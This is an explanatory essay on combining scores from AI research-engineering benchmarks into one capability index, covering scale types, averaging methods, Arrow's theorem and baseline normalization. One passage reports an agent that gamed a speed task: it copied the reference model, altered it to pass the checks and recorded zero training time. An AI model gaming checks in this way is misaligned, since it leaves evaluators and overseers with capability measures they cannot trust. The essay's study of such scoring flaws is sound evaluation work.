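# Can Scores from Different AI Research Tasks Be Put on One Capability Scale?

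## The tasks, their scores and the reasons for combining them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write code, run it, read the result and try again. AI developers and outside evaluators now give agents small research projects, of the kind that machine-learning engineers do for a living, and measure how far each agent gets. The results come in different units, such as milliseconds, a quantity called loss, or the percentage of problems solved. Evaluators often combine scores from several tasks or benchmarks into one number, called an aggregate index, which people then use to say which agent is better at AI research and by how much.

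Suppose one agent makes a GPU kernel run 200 times faster and another lowers a language model's training loss by 0.1. Which is the better researcher?

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that most AI models train and run on. A kernel is a piece of low-level code that carries out one function on that chip, and writing a good one depends largely on arranging data in memory so that the chip can reach it quickly. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the data it is learning from. For a language model, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower is better, and a drop of 0.1 means that the model gives the right next word roughly 10% more probability. Research tasks mostly score the loss on text held back from training, because a model can memorize the text it trains on. Several of the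 tasks below involve fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at one job, such as answering questions.

### How an agent takes the test

Most suites of research tasks follow much the same procedure. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a recent suite of 45 tasks that the company Scale AI assembled with about 60 researchers. The agent starts with instructions, code, data and a weak but working baseline solution. It has a sealed-off computer and a fixed allowance of time and computing power, at most the equivalent of twelve hours on one H100, a common data-center GPU. Within that allowance, it can edit code, train models and check its progress with a supplied script any number of times. When the agent stops or runs out of time, a grading program moves the submission to a clean environment and runs a test that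 the agent has never seen, so that the agent can't tune its solution to the test.

Scores depend partly on luck, so evaluators run each task more than once. Yi and Gosai give each model three attempts at every task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives them six, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating before METR counts the results.

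A drawback of the procedure is that the suite can include only work that a program can grade. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for sensible value judgments, although open-endedness and such judgments both matter a good deal in actual research.

### RE-Bench

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Bench, in November 2024. Each of its seven tasks, which its designers call environments, involves making something run faster, lowering a loss, or raising a rate of wins or correct answers. Kwa and colleagues list the scoring function for each task.

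| Task | What the agent must do | What the scorer records |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Cut the running time of a fine-tuning script without changing its behavior | Logarithm of the time the script takes to fine-tune a model on 1,000 data points |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a GPU kernel that computes the running total of a function | Logarithm of the time taken on 100 billion random inputs |
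| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a scrambled embedding layer (the part that turns words into numbers) | Logarithm of the loss minus 1.5, on held-back web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict, from small training runs, the best trade-off between model size and training length in a much larger one | Loss at the chosen settings, plus the error in the agent's own forecast of that loss |
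| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations | Logarithm of the loss minus 1.5, on held-back web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a useful chatbot | Average percentage of comparisons won against two other versions of GPT-2, with another language model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write the prompts and surrounding code with which an older model, GPT-3.5, solves programming problems in the language Rust | Percentage solved out of 175 held-back problems |

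The scores on the seven tasks reflect their designers' choices about what counts as progress, even before anybody combines them. Taking the logarithm of running time gives equal credit for equal ratios, so going from 100 seconds to 50 is worth the same as going from 2 seconds to 1. A 200-fold speedup lowers the natural logarithm of running time by 5.3, whatever the starting time.

The loss tasks, by contrast, subtract 1.5 from the loss before taking the logarithm, so the same reduction changes the score more as the loss nears 1.5. Cutting the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 moves the score by 0.07, while cutting it from 1.8 to 1.7 moves it by 0.41, almost six times as much. That weighting may well be right, since the last improvements are usually the hardest, but the ratio depends on the designer's choice of constant. The Scaling Law score is itself a small index that adds a loss to a forecasting error,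 so an agent with slightly worse settings and a better forecast can tie with one that has better settings and a worse forecast.

Unlike many suites, RE-Bench includes data on human performance. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. In 82% of the attempts, the expert scored above zero, which on RE-Bench's scale means improving on the baseline. In the other 18%, the expert failed to improve the working code they were given. In 24% of all attempts, the expert matched or beat the reference solution, which was written by an expert, is not shown to test-takers, and marks a score of one.

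The meaning of the comparison depends on who these specialists were. In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, METR researcher Neev Parikh said that some came from METR's professional network, some were graduate students from top programs, and many were applicants for engineering jobs at METR who had passed earlier rounds. METR matched people to tasks in their own field, and most did only one. They could browse the internet and use language models, which may have raised the human scores, as Kwa and colleagues point out. The task designers wrote the reference solutions, spending a few days to a week on each. The 71 attempts over seven tasks average about ten per task, which is a small sample for judging what an expert can do on any one of them.

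In late 2024, the leading models scored between the tenth and fortieth percentile of human experts over eight hours. They often made measurable progress within fifteen minutes, while people spent most of the first two hours reading and getting oriented, but the models later tended to get stuck repeating one approach. Leading models have since passed the human average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a compilation of METR's run logs, reports a success rate of 1% for o1-preview, a leading model of 2024, and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Success here means reaching the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Much of the increase came between Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. On four of the tasks, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, compared with between none and half for Opus 4.5.

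### What people want from one number

Newer suites, such as AutoLab, have more tasks and more kinds of unit. *AIM* (2026) describes one AutoLab task in which the agent trains a model to predict video and is scored on image quality, and another in which it picks 5,000 of 50,000 training examples for fine-tuning. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven models on 36 AutoLab tasks: 15 in system optimization, 10 puzzles, 7 in model development and 4 in GPU programming. A reader would learn very little from seven models' results on all 36 tasks in their original units, so some summary is unavoidable. But a plain average would give system optimization 42% of the weight and GPU programming 11%, only because of how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

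The most common use of a combined score is to rank models. RSI Bench (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first among 13 models, with an average of 29.7 on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 100 is the best score theoretically possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is second at 27.4. A model that won every task would rank first without an average, but when different models win different tasks, the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) faces a more basic obstacle to combining scores, because it tests agents on machine-learning competitions whose metrics "differ in scale and direction". Some metrics rise as a solution improves and others fall, so they have to be put in the same direction before they can be averaged.

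People also use an index to follow progress over time. A ranking needs only the order of the scores to be right, but to say that progress is speeding up, the distances between scores must be meaningful too. Yi and Gosai point out that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 29.7 where GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier, scored 24.9, and they take this as a sign that capability is improving quickly. That reading assumes that 4.8 points is a large gain, and that it would be about as large if the scores had started at 5 or at 80. Some common measure is still needed, however. Kwa and colleagues complain that individual benchmarks saturate so fast that no single one can compare GPT-2 with a model from 2025. The problem persists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

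Evaluators can avoid having to combine scores from different tasks by using only one task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script and were randomly assigned one of two models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of active work, a 1.8-fold speedup. This comparison requires no conversion between units, because everyone worked on the same script and the result is measured in hours, but the finding applies only to that script.

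The highest-stakes use of a single scale is deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards they need. Evaluators watch AI research capability closely. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR treats it as an early warning, since a model that is good at AI research could help to improve itself and so gain other abilities quickly. For safety decisions, a model's position on the scale needs to correspond to something it could do outside the test, and its rank among other models doesn't matter.

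### Validity belongs to the conclusion

In educational testing, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself, though people often ask whether a benchmark is valid. A conclusion is valid to the extent that evidence and reasoning support it, so people can draw both valid and invalid conclusions from the same score.

GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best, averaged over 45 tasks. This result is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The claim that it is the best of the 13 models at AI research is larger, because it depends on whether the tasks represent AI research and whether the weights are reasonable. Yi and Gosai's main conclusion, that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, also depends on their hypothesis that an AI would at least need to be proficient at tasks like these before it could improve itself.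 If they are right, a low score is good evidence that a model has not reached that threshold. A high score would be weaker evidence that a model had crossed it, because self-improvement might require more than proficiency at these tasks.

A conclusion drawn from a score can also be wrong on a single task, before any averaging. Parikh described an agent that was asked to speed up a fine-tuning script and skipped the training altogether. It copied the reference model, altered it slightly to pass the checks, and recorded a training time of zero. That time was accurate, but it wasn't evidence that the agent was good at speeding up training. Kernel speedups can mislead in a subtler way. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares a kernel's speedup when timed alone with its speedup inside the training of a real model, and counts the kernel as a cheat if less than half of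 the gain remains or the kernel crashes. Even a genuine 200-fold speedup may matter little. If the kernel took up 5% of the training time, the whole run finishes only about 5% sooner.

A construct is what a test's designers want it to measure, such as reading speed or skill at writing GPU code. RE-Bench's designers chose different constructs for different tasks. Parikh conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that no engineer will ever need to build a language model without division; the ban is meant to make the usual tricks useless so that the agent has to be creative. Fix Embedding tests the ability to diagnose and repair a broken model, and the GPT-2 task tests competent routine engineering. An average over all seven tasks needs its own construct, something like "ability to do AI research", and it is an open question whether the tasks have enough in common for that phrase to describe a single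 ability. RSI Bench gives some reason for doubt. Its agents make real progress on infrastructure and the later stages of training, but none of the 13 averages more than 6.2 on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text.

RE-Bench's scoring functions give the agent that sped up the kernel a fall of 5.3, and the agent that lowered the loss a fall of 0.07 or 0.41, depending on where the loss started. The scores don't show that the first agent is 13 or 77 times better as a researcher. No fact about kernels or language models determines how many halvings of running time are worth a tenth of a point of loss, so whoever builds the index has to choose how to convert one into the other, and an evaluator who simply averages the scores has made that choice too.

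## Units, scale invariance and when an average means something

An index's ranking of AI agents should not depend on whether running times are recorded in seconds or milliseconds. Other choices, such as how to weigh running time against loss, do affect the ranking. Measurement theory, which psychologists and mathematicians developed in the mid-twentieth century, offers a way to tell which conclusions depend on an arbitrary choice of unit and which hold in any unit.

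### Four kinds of scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) distinguished four kinds of scale by how freely the numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. He was responding to a British committee that had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted changes | Example |
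|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same and which differ | Any relabeling that keeps different things apart | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, periods of time |

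A permitted change of scale produces numbers that are just as good as the old ones. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, therefore call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change. This property is called scale invariance. If today's high was 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100, today was 10% hotter in Fahrenheit but 15% hotter in Celsius (43.3 against 37.8), so the percentage is meaningless unless the scale is specified. The claim that January was warmer on average than February passes the test, because switching to Celsius shifts and shrinks both averages in the same way and so preserves their order.

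Comparisons of average ordinal scores are not meaningful, because a change that keeps the order can still stretch one part of the scale more than another. Comparisons of medians are meaningful, according to Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*. They also point out that a meaningful statement can be false. If a man says he weighs 1,000 times what he weighed last year, his statement is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

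The test is stricter for an aggregate index because its components are measured on several scales. Roberts and colleagues require a conclusion to hold when each scale changes independently of the others, for instance when one task's times are converted to milliseconds while another's stay in seconds.

### The football numbers

Many statisticians never accepted that the type of scale should decide which calculations are allowed. Their favorite text is a two-page parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor, who taught his students that it is wrong to average test scores, sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician averages the numbers despite the professor's protests. The mean is 54.3 for everything originally in the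 machine and 50.3 for the 1,600 numbers that the freshmen bought. The professor then draws more than a billion samples of 1,600 and finds only two with a mean that far off. Shirt numbers are purely nominal, but the statistician could still use their average to infer that somebody had probably tampered with the machine.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, defend Stevens by asking what the statistician was measuring. On the field, the numbers only identify players. But the statistician draws a conclusion about the machine, and the average number it issues measures its bias on an interval scale. The same numbers can therefore form a nominal scale when used to measure one property and an interval scale when used to measure another.

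A kernel's running time is a ratio-scale measurement of the kernel, but when an evaluator uses it to measure an agent's research ability, the ratio no longer has an obvious meaning. The evaluator can't tell from running times alone whether going from a 100-fold to a 200-fold speedup took as much skill as going from 1-fold to 2-fold.

Stevens himself gave part of a more relaxed answer to his objection. He conceded that psychologists average ordinal scores all the time, often with fruitful results, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Lord and Melvin Novick went further in 1968, in a passage that Moses (2025) quotes in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*. They said they would sometimes treat scores as interval measurements even when the testing procedure supported only an order, and that this should be judged by how useful the resulting scale turned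 out to be. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had reasoned in much the same way about their 1905 intelligence test. They thought it gave a classification rather than a true measure, but that the classification would serve as a measure for practical purposes.

That seems a fair defense for a test with a track record. A college can check whether admission scores predict students' later grades. The same defense would apply to an index of AI research ability only if the index predicted something outside the test.

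### Running time, loss and win rate

Running time is a ratio scale because it has a true zero and only its unit is arbitrary. RE-Bench scores two tasks by the logarithm of running time, which fits Stevens's rule that logarithms are allowed only for ratio scales. Switching from seconds to milliseconds adds 6.9 to the natural logarithm of every agent's time and doesn't change the differences between agents.

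Loss is harder to classify. The base of the logarithm sets its unit, and changing from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every loss by 1.44. A loss of zero means that the model gave a probability of 100% to every word that came next. Formally, then, loss looks like a ratio scale. But people don't write predictably enough for any model to reach zero on ordinary text, and nobody knows exactly what the lowest achievable loss is. A fall from 3.0 to 1.5 halves the loss, but if the lowest achievable loss is near 1.5, it is also nearly all the improvement possible. Equal drops in loss aren't necessarily equal achievements either, and RE-Bench's scoring gives more credit for a drop of a given size when the loss is near 1.5.

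Researchers also report the same result as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, the same as guessing among 20 equally likely words. Loss and perplexity always rank models identically on a single text, but their averages over several texts can rank them differently. Suppose one model has losses of 2.0 and 4.0 on two texts, and another has 3.1 on both. The first model has a better average loss (3.0 versus 3.1) but a worse average perplexity (31 versus 22).

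Percentages of problems solved and win rates run from 0 to 100, so they have no unit to change, but there is still more than one natural way to read them. Going from 50% to 60% solved and going from 89% to 99% are both gains of ten points, but the first removes a fifth of the failures and the second removes ten-elevenths. A win rate also depends on the opponent. On RE-Bench's chatbot task, every agent's percentage would fall against stronger opponents, though not necessarily by the same amount, and the order of the agents could change.

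### Averaging running times

Even when every task is scored by running time, the choice of average can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose agents A and B each speed up two programs, which then take the following times.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Total | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 s | 30 s | 32 s | 7.7 s |
| Agent B | 8 s | 10 s | 18 s | 8.9 s |

Evaluators often divide each time by some standard before averaging, so that a long program doesn't dominate the average. If A's times are the standard, A scores 1 on both programs and B scores 4 and 0.33, which average 2.17, so B looks more than twice as slow. If B's times are the standard, B scores 1 on both programs and A scores 0.25 and 3, which average 1.63, so A looks slower. Both calculations use the same four measurements and differ only in the unit chosen for each program, so "B is slower on average" fails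 the test of meaningfulness.

In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, a 1986 article about comparing computers, Philip Fleming and John Wallace proposed the geometric mean as a remedy. For two numbers, it is the square root of their product. A's geometric mean is √(2 × 30), or 7.7 seconds, and B's is √(8 × 10), or 8.9 seconds, so B takes 1.15 times as long. With A's times as the standard, B's scores of 4 and 0.33 have a geometric mean of 1.15. With B's times as the standard, A's scores of 0.25 and 3 have a geometric mean of 0.87, which again means B takes 1.15 times as long. In general, changing the unit on one program multiplies both agents' geometric means by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

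This works because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the ordinary average of the logarithms, and a change of unit only adds a constant to each logarithm. Suppes and Zinnes illustrated the general point with the claim that each person's height and weight add up to the same total. The claim is meaningless when both quantities are on ratio scales, but it would be meaningful if the only free choice in each scale were an added constant. Mathematicians have since studied which ways of merging several people's numerical judgments survive changes of scale and also meet simple conditions, such as returning *x* when every judgment is *x*. According to a review of *On the possible merging functions*, only the arithmetic mean qualifies in many cases, and only the geometric mean qualifies in even more.

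The computer architect Smith (1988) was the main critic of this remedy, in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. He granted that the geometric mean gives the same answer whichever machine is the standard, but called it "consistently wrong". For Smith, the faster computer is the one that finishes the same work in less time. By that measure B is faster, with a total of 18 seconds against A's 32, although B's geometric mean is worse. He found the same conflict in one of Fleming and Wallace's own tables, where one processor was the slowest of three by weighted average time and the fastest by geometric mean. He advised adding up the times first and dividing by a standard afterward, if at all.

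Smith criticized averages of speeds even more strongly. In his example, one computer takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 seconds on another, while a rival takes 20 seconds on each. The first computer averages 50.1 million operations per second and the rival 5.0 million, though the first needs 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and the rival needs only 40. An average of speedups has the same defect. An agent that achieves a 200-fold speedup on one task and none on two others has an average speedup of 67, nearly all of it from the first task. Smith showed that the different means differ little when a machine's speeds on two programs are within a factor of two of each other, but can differ by orders of magnitude when one speed is a thousand times the other.

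The dispute is about what the programs represent. If a company will run exactly these two programs every night, Smith is right, and the company should care about the total. John Mashey later defended the geometric mean for suites whose programs are a sample from a much larger population and don't represent any one user's workload. Research tasks are closer to Mashey's case. Their designers decide how much data each program processes, and the total depends on that decision. If the designer had given Program 2 a tenth of the data, and its running times had fallen to a tenth, A's total would have been 5 seconds and B's 9. A would have won on total time without any change in either agent's work. The geometric mean would still have put B behind by a factor of 1.15.

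Scale invariance does not make the geometric mean fair. It treats halving the time as equally valuable on every task, even though one program may be full of obvious waste and another already close to the hardware's limit. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) raises this problem for averaged scores in general, since an average gives more reward for work on tasks where gains are easier. Changing the units will not reveal the problem, because the difficulty of improving on a task does not depend on them.

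### Why the same remedy fails for loss and win rate

The geometric mean works only when everyone agrees where zero is, as they do for running times. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* gives the example of temperatures in Fahrenheit, where the geometric mean fails because its meaning changes when the zero point moves.

Loss is best measured from its lowest achievable value, but that floor is unknown, and the ranking of two agents can depend on the estimate used. Suppose agent A reaches losses of 1.7 and 3.0 on two tasks and agent B reaches 1.9 and 2.6. The geometric means of the raw losses are 2.26 for A and 2.22 for B, so B is slightly ahead because lower is better. RE-Bench subtracts 1.5 before taking logarithms. This leaves A with distances from the floor of 0.2 and 1.5 and B with 0.4 and 1.1. Their geometric means are 0.55 and 0.66, so A is ahead. A takes the lead once the assumed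 floor passes 0.8. Subtracting 1.5 is probably better than subtracting nothing, but it is still a guess about how predictable language is.

It is equally natural to count successes or failures as a percentage, but the geometric mean can rank two agents differently depending on which is counted. Suppose A solves 90% of the problems on one task and 50% on another, while B solves 70% on both. B has the higher geometric mean success rate, 70% to 67%, but A has the lower geometric mean failure rate, 22% to 30%. A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, so an agent that solves none of RE-Bench's 175 Rust problems would have a geometric mean success rate of zero however well it did on the other tasks.

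### Ranks in place of scores

Evaluators can avoid all these conversions by keeping only the order of the scores. They rank the agents on each task and then combine the ranks, most simply by averaging them. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, gives an agent a point for every rival it beats on every task. A head-to-head win rate is the fraction of those comparisons that the agent wins. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, note that the Borda count and the average win rate always produce the same ranking. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, proposed replacing average scores with a set of voting rules, partly because such rules can handle missing results.

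Ranks stay the same under any change that keeps the order. Once the evaluator has settled which direction is better, the ranking on each task doesn't depend on whether results are reported in seconds or milliseconds, as loss or perplexity, or as successes or failures. But ranks discard the size of every difference. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that a performance difference of 0.0001 counts the same as one of 1,000 once only the order remains. In the example of the two programs, A and B tie with one win each. An agent that beats its rivals very slightly on four tasks and fails completely on a fifth can still rank first overall.

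Another, less obvious weakness of ranks is that adding a third agent can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose agent P beats agent Q on three tasks and loses to it on two, so P leads by three wins to two. A third agent, R, then comes last on the three tasks P won and second, ahead of P, on the two Q won. P now has six wins, three over Q and three over R, but Q has seven, two over P and five over R. Q has taken the lead even though neither P nor Q performed any differently.

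Gordienko and colleagues found this happening with real models. They used results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from HELM, an evaluation suite that records speed and length of output as well as accuracy. For high-school world history, they ordered 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

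### Arrow's theorem

A majority vote between each pair of models prevents this kind of reversal. If P beats Q on most tasks, P ranks above Q regardless of how R scores. But the results of these votes can form a cycle. On MMLU's formal-logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the votes produced no winner and no ranking. When they searched across different sets of three models and three measures, they found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

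The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer rule can escape every difficulty of this kind. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. Consider any rule that takes the rankings on several tasks and produces one overall ranking of three or more models. One would like it to have these properties:

- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
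- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task settles the overall ranking by itself.

Arrow's theorem says that no rule has all of them. The Borda count violates the third condition, and votes between pairs violate the first.

The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the agents on each task. The geometric mean of running times avoids it by also using how many times faster A is than B, which doesn't depend on any third agent. Interval scales don't provide a similar way out when each task has its own unit and its own zero. If A wins on one task and B on another, changing the first task's unit can make A's lead there arbitrarily large, so the two agents' scores establish only who won each task. A third agent, C, would make the size of the lead measurable, since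 A's lead over B as a fraction of B's lead over C stays the same under any change of unit and zero. But then the comparison of A and B depends on C, which the third condition rules out. An evaluator who wants the size of a lead to count therefore has to choose two fixed points on each task's scale, as RE-Bench does by setting the baseline at zero and the reference solution at one.

Gordienko and colleagues would give up the first condition. Real measures don't disagree in every possible way, and if their disagreements follow certain patterns, votes between pairs of models always give a consistent ranking when the number of measures is odd. In one such pattern, called single-peakedness, the models fit along a line, say from the fastest to the most accurate, and each measure ranks models lower the further they are from its own best point on the line. In nearly 200,000 combinations of models,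 measures and MMLU subjects, votes between pairs gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

Much of that agreement comes from using measures that are nearly identical. The ranking was always consistent with three versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one version of accuracy and two measures of efficiency. On OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, only 40 of 80 datasets gave a full ranking, although on another 21 one model still beat all the others. When no model wins overall, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, and choosing among them by whatever the user cares about most.

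### Diversity against stability

These problems don't arise when every task in a suite ranks the models the same way, but then a single task would give the same ranking. Zhang and Hardt measured how much stability a benchmark loses when its tasks disagree. Their measure of diversity runs from 0, when every task gives the same ranking, to 1, when the rankings agree no more than random ones would. To measure stability in benchmarks that average scores, they imagined replacing some of the correct answers on a task with random ones. This would pull every model's score on that task toward the score for guessing, shrinking the gaps between models but keeping their order. In Stevens's terms, it is a permitted change on an interval scale. They then searched for the combination of these changes across tasks that altered the overall ranking most.

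Across seven well-known benchmarks, the more diverse ones were much less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of pairs of models that changed places. SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and in the worst case a model moved a third of the way up or down the ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82. A model could move 86% of the way up or down its ranking, and more than half of all pairs could swap. Zhang and Hardt also tested eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate. They kept the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones chosen to disrupt the ranking as much as possible. In more than half of the benchmarks, some top model moved by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at about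 0.6, perhaps because they had to estimate missing scores.

These are worst cases, and some are extreme. The search could randomize up to 99% of a task's answers, or more in some benchmarks, which practically removes the task from the suite. When Zhang and Hardt required at least half of the answers on every task to stay intact, the largest move on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 86% to 45% of the list, and 13% of pairs changed places. That is still a lot of movement for a change that doesn't alter the order of the models on any task.

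Suites of AI research tasks such as AutoLab are deliberately diverse, so their designers can't expect rankings as stable as SuperGLUE's. But they can check how much a result depends on the units by recomputing the ranking with perplexity instead of loss, failure rates instead of success rates, and a different guess at the floor. If one agent stays ahead of another in every version, its lead doesn't depend on those choices. If the two change places, it is more accurate to report that they are good at different tasks.

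## Scoring against a baseline and a reference solution

Like RE-Bench, most suites of research tasks give the baseline a score of 0 and the hidden reference solution a higher fixed score, usually 1. The agent's own score depends on where its result falls relative to those two:

normalized score = (agent's result − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline)

If the baseline kernel takes 100 milliseconds, the reference solution takes 10 and the agent's version takes 55, the score is (55 − 100) ÷ (10 − 100), or 0.5. Both differences are negative and the signs cancel, so the same formula works whether lower or higher is better. Converting every time to seconds divides the top and bottom by 1,000, which leaves the score unchanged, and adding a constant to every result changes neither difference. Normalized scores therefore stay the same under every change that Stevens permitted on an interval scale, and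 evaluators can average a kernel's score with a loss score without the choice of units affecting the result.

The two anchors set a scale's zero point and unit, but not how the other scores are spaced. If an evaluator took the logarithm of each running time before applying the formula, the baseline would still score 0 and the reference 1, but the agent at 55 milliseconds would drop from 0.5 to 0.26. The anchors also don't establish whether one unit is the same achievement on two tasks. A score of 1 means "as good as the reference" on both, but one reference might be an afternoon's work and the other the best entry in an international competition. Baselines and references are scoring anchors that each belong to a single task, so they don't connect tasks the way linking anchors, such as shared questions, connect two school exams.

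### How three suites use the formula

RE-Bench applies the formula to the output of each task's scoring function, so the scoring function determines the shape of the scale. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, so a score of 1 is well above what an expert typically achieves in a working day.

The same METR report gives some evidence on whether equal scores on different tasks are equal achievements. On a larger suite that includes the RE-Bench tasks, METR counted any score of 0.8 or more as a success. It thought this threshold was appropriate for the vast majority of tasks but probably too high for some and too low for others, and it planned to set a separate threshold for each task.

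*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven tasks from competitions at machine-learning conferences, such as predicting rainfall from satellite images. It sets the baseline at 0 and the top human entry in each competition at 100. Agents that did worse than the baseline got negative scores. Each agent had eight attempts per task, and only the best counted. The leading agent, built on Google's gemini-exp-1206, closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

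Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, use two formulas. Where improvements often span orders of magnitude, as they do for running times, the score is logarithmic:

score = ½ × log(baseline ÷ agent's result) ÷ log(baseline ÷ reference)

The reference solution scores 0.5. To score 1.0, an agent has to achieve the square of the reference's speedup over the baseline. One task is to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models. The baseline takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, a 7.5-fold speedup, so a full score requires a 56-fold speedup, to about 13 milliseconds. Claude Opus 4.6 got down to about 18 milliseconds in its best run and scored 0.94.

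For most of the other tasks, Xu and colleagues use the ordinary linear formula, which gives the reference solution a score of 1.0. They clip scores under both formulas, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Then they average the scores over three runs and all 36 tasks.

An agent that exactly matched every reference solution would average only about 0.7, because the logarithmic formula covers 21 tasks and the linear one covers 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 17 models that Xu and colleagues tested, averaged 0.68, so it did about as well as the reference solutions would have. A reader who took 1.0 for expert level would wrongly conclude that it was a third short of the experts. Its score of 0.67 on system optimization means it did better than the reference, while its similar score of 0.63 on model development means it did worse.

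Other designers have put the reference elsewhere on the scale. *MLS-Bench* (2026) scores results on a curve that gives the reference 0.5. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tests agents on problems such as tuning databases. When the best possible result is unknown, it gives the reference 0.6, and better results approach 1 without reaching it.

| Suite | Score at the reference | Shape up to the reference | Beyond the reference |
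|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1 | Straight line, after the task's own scoring function | Keeps rising |
| MLRC-Bench | 100 | Straight line | Keeps rising |
| AutoLab, mostly speed tasks | 0.5 | Logarithmic | Rises to 1, then stops |
| AutoLab, other tasks | 1 | Straight line | Stops |
| *MLS-Bench* | 0.5 | Curve | Rises toward 1 |
| *Agentic BBO* | 0.6 | Straight line | Flattens out toward 1 |

### Two agents and three rankings

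These choices can decide which agent ranks first. Suppose agents P and Q each attempt two tasks. On the kernel task, the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and the reference takes 10. P reaches 20 milliseconds and Q reaches 5. On the language-model task, the baseline has a loss of 3.0 and the reference has a loss of 2.0. P reaches 1.9 and Q reaches 2.2. Q therefore does better on the kernel task and P on the language-model task. The table shows three ways to score these four results, without clipping.

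| Scoring | P: kernel, loss | P's average | Q: kernel, loss | Q's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear on both tasks | 0.89, 1.10 | **0.99** | 1.06, 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Logarithmic on the kernel | 0.70, 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.30, 0.80 | **1.05** |
| Logarithmic on the kernel, loss reference weakened to 2.6 | 0.70, 2.75 | **1.72** | 1.30, 2.00 | 1.65 |

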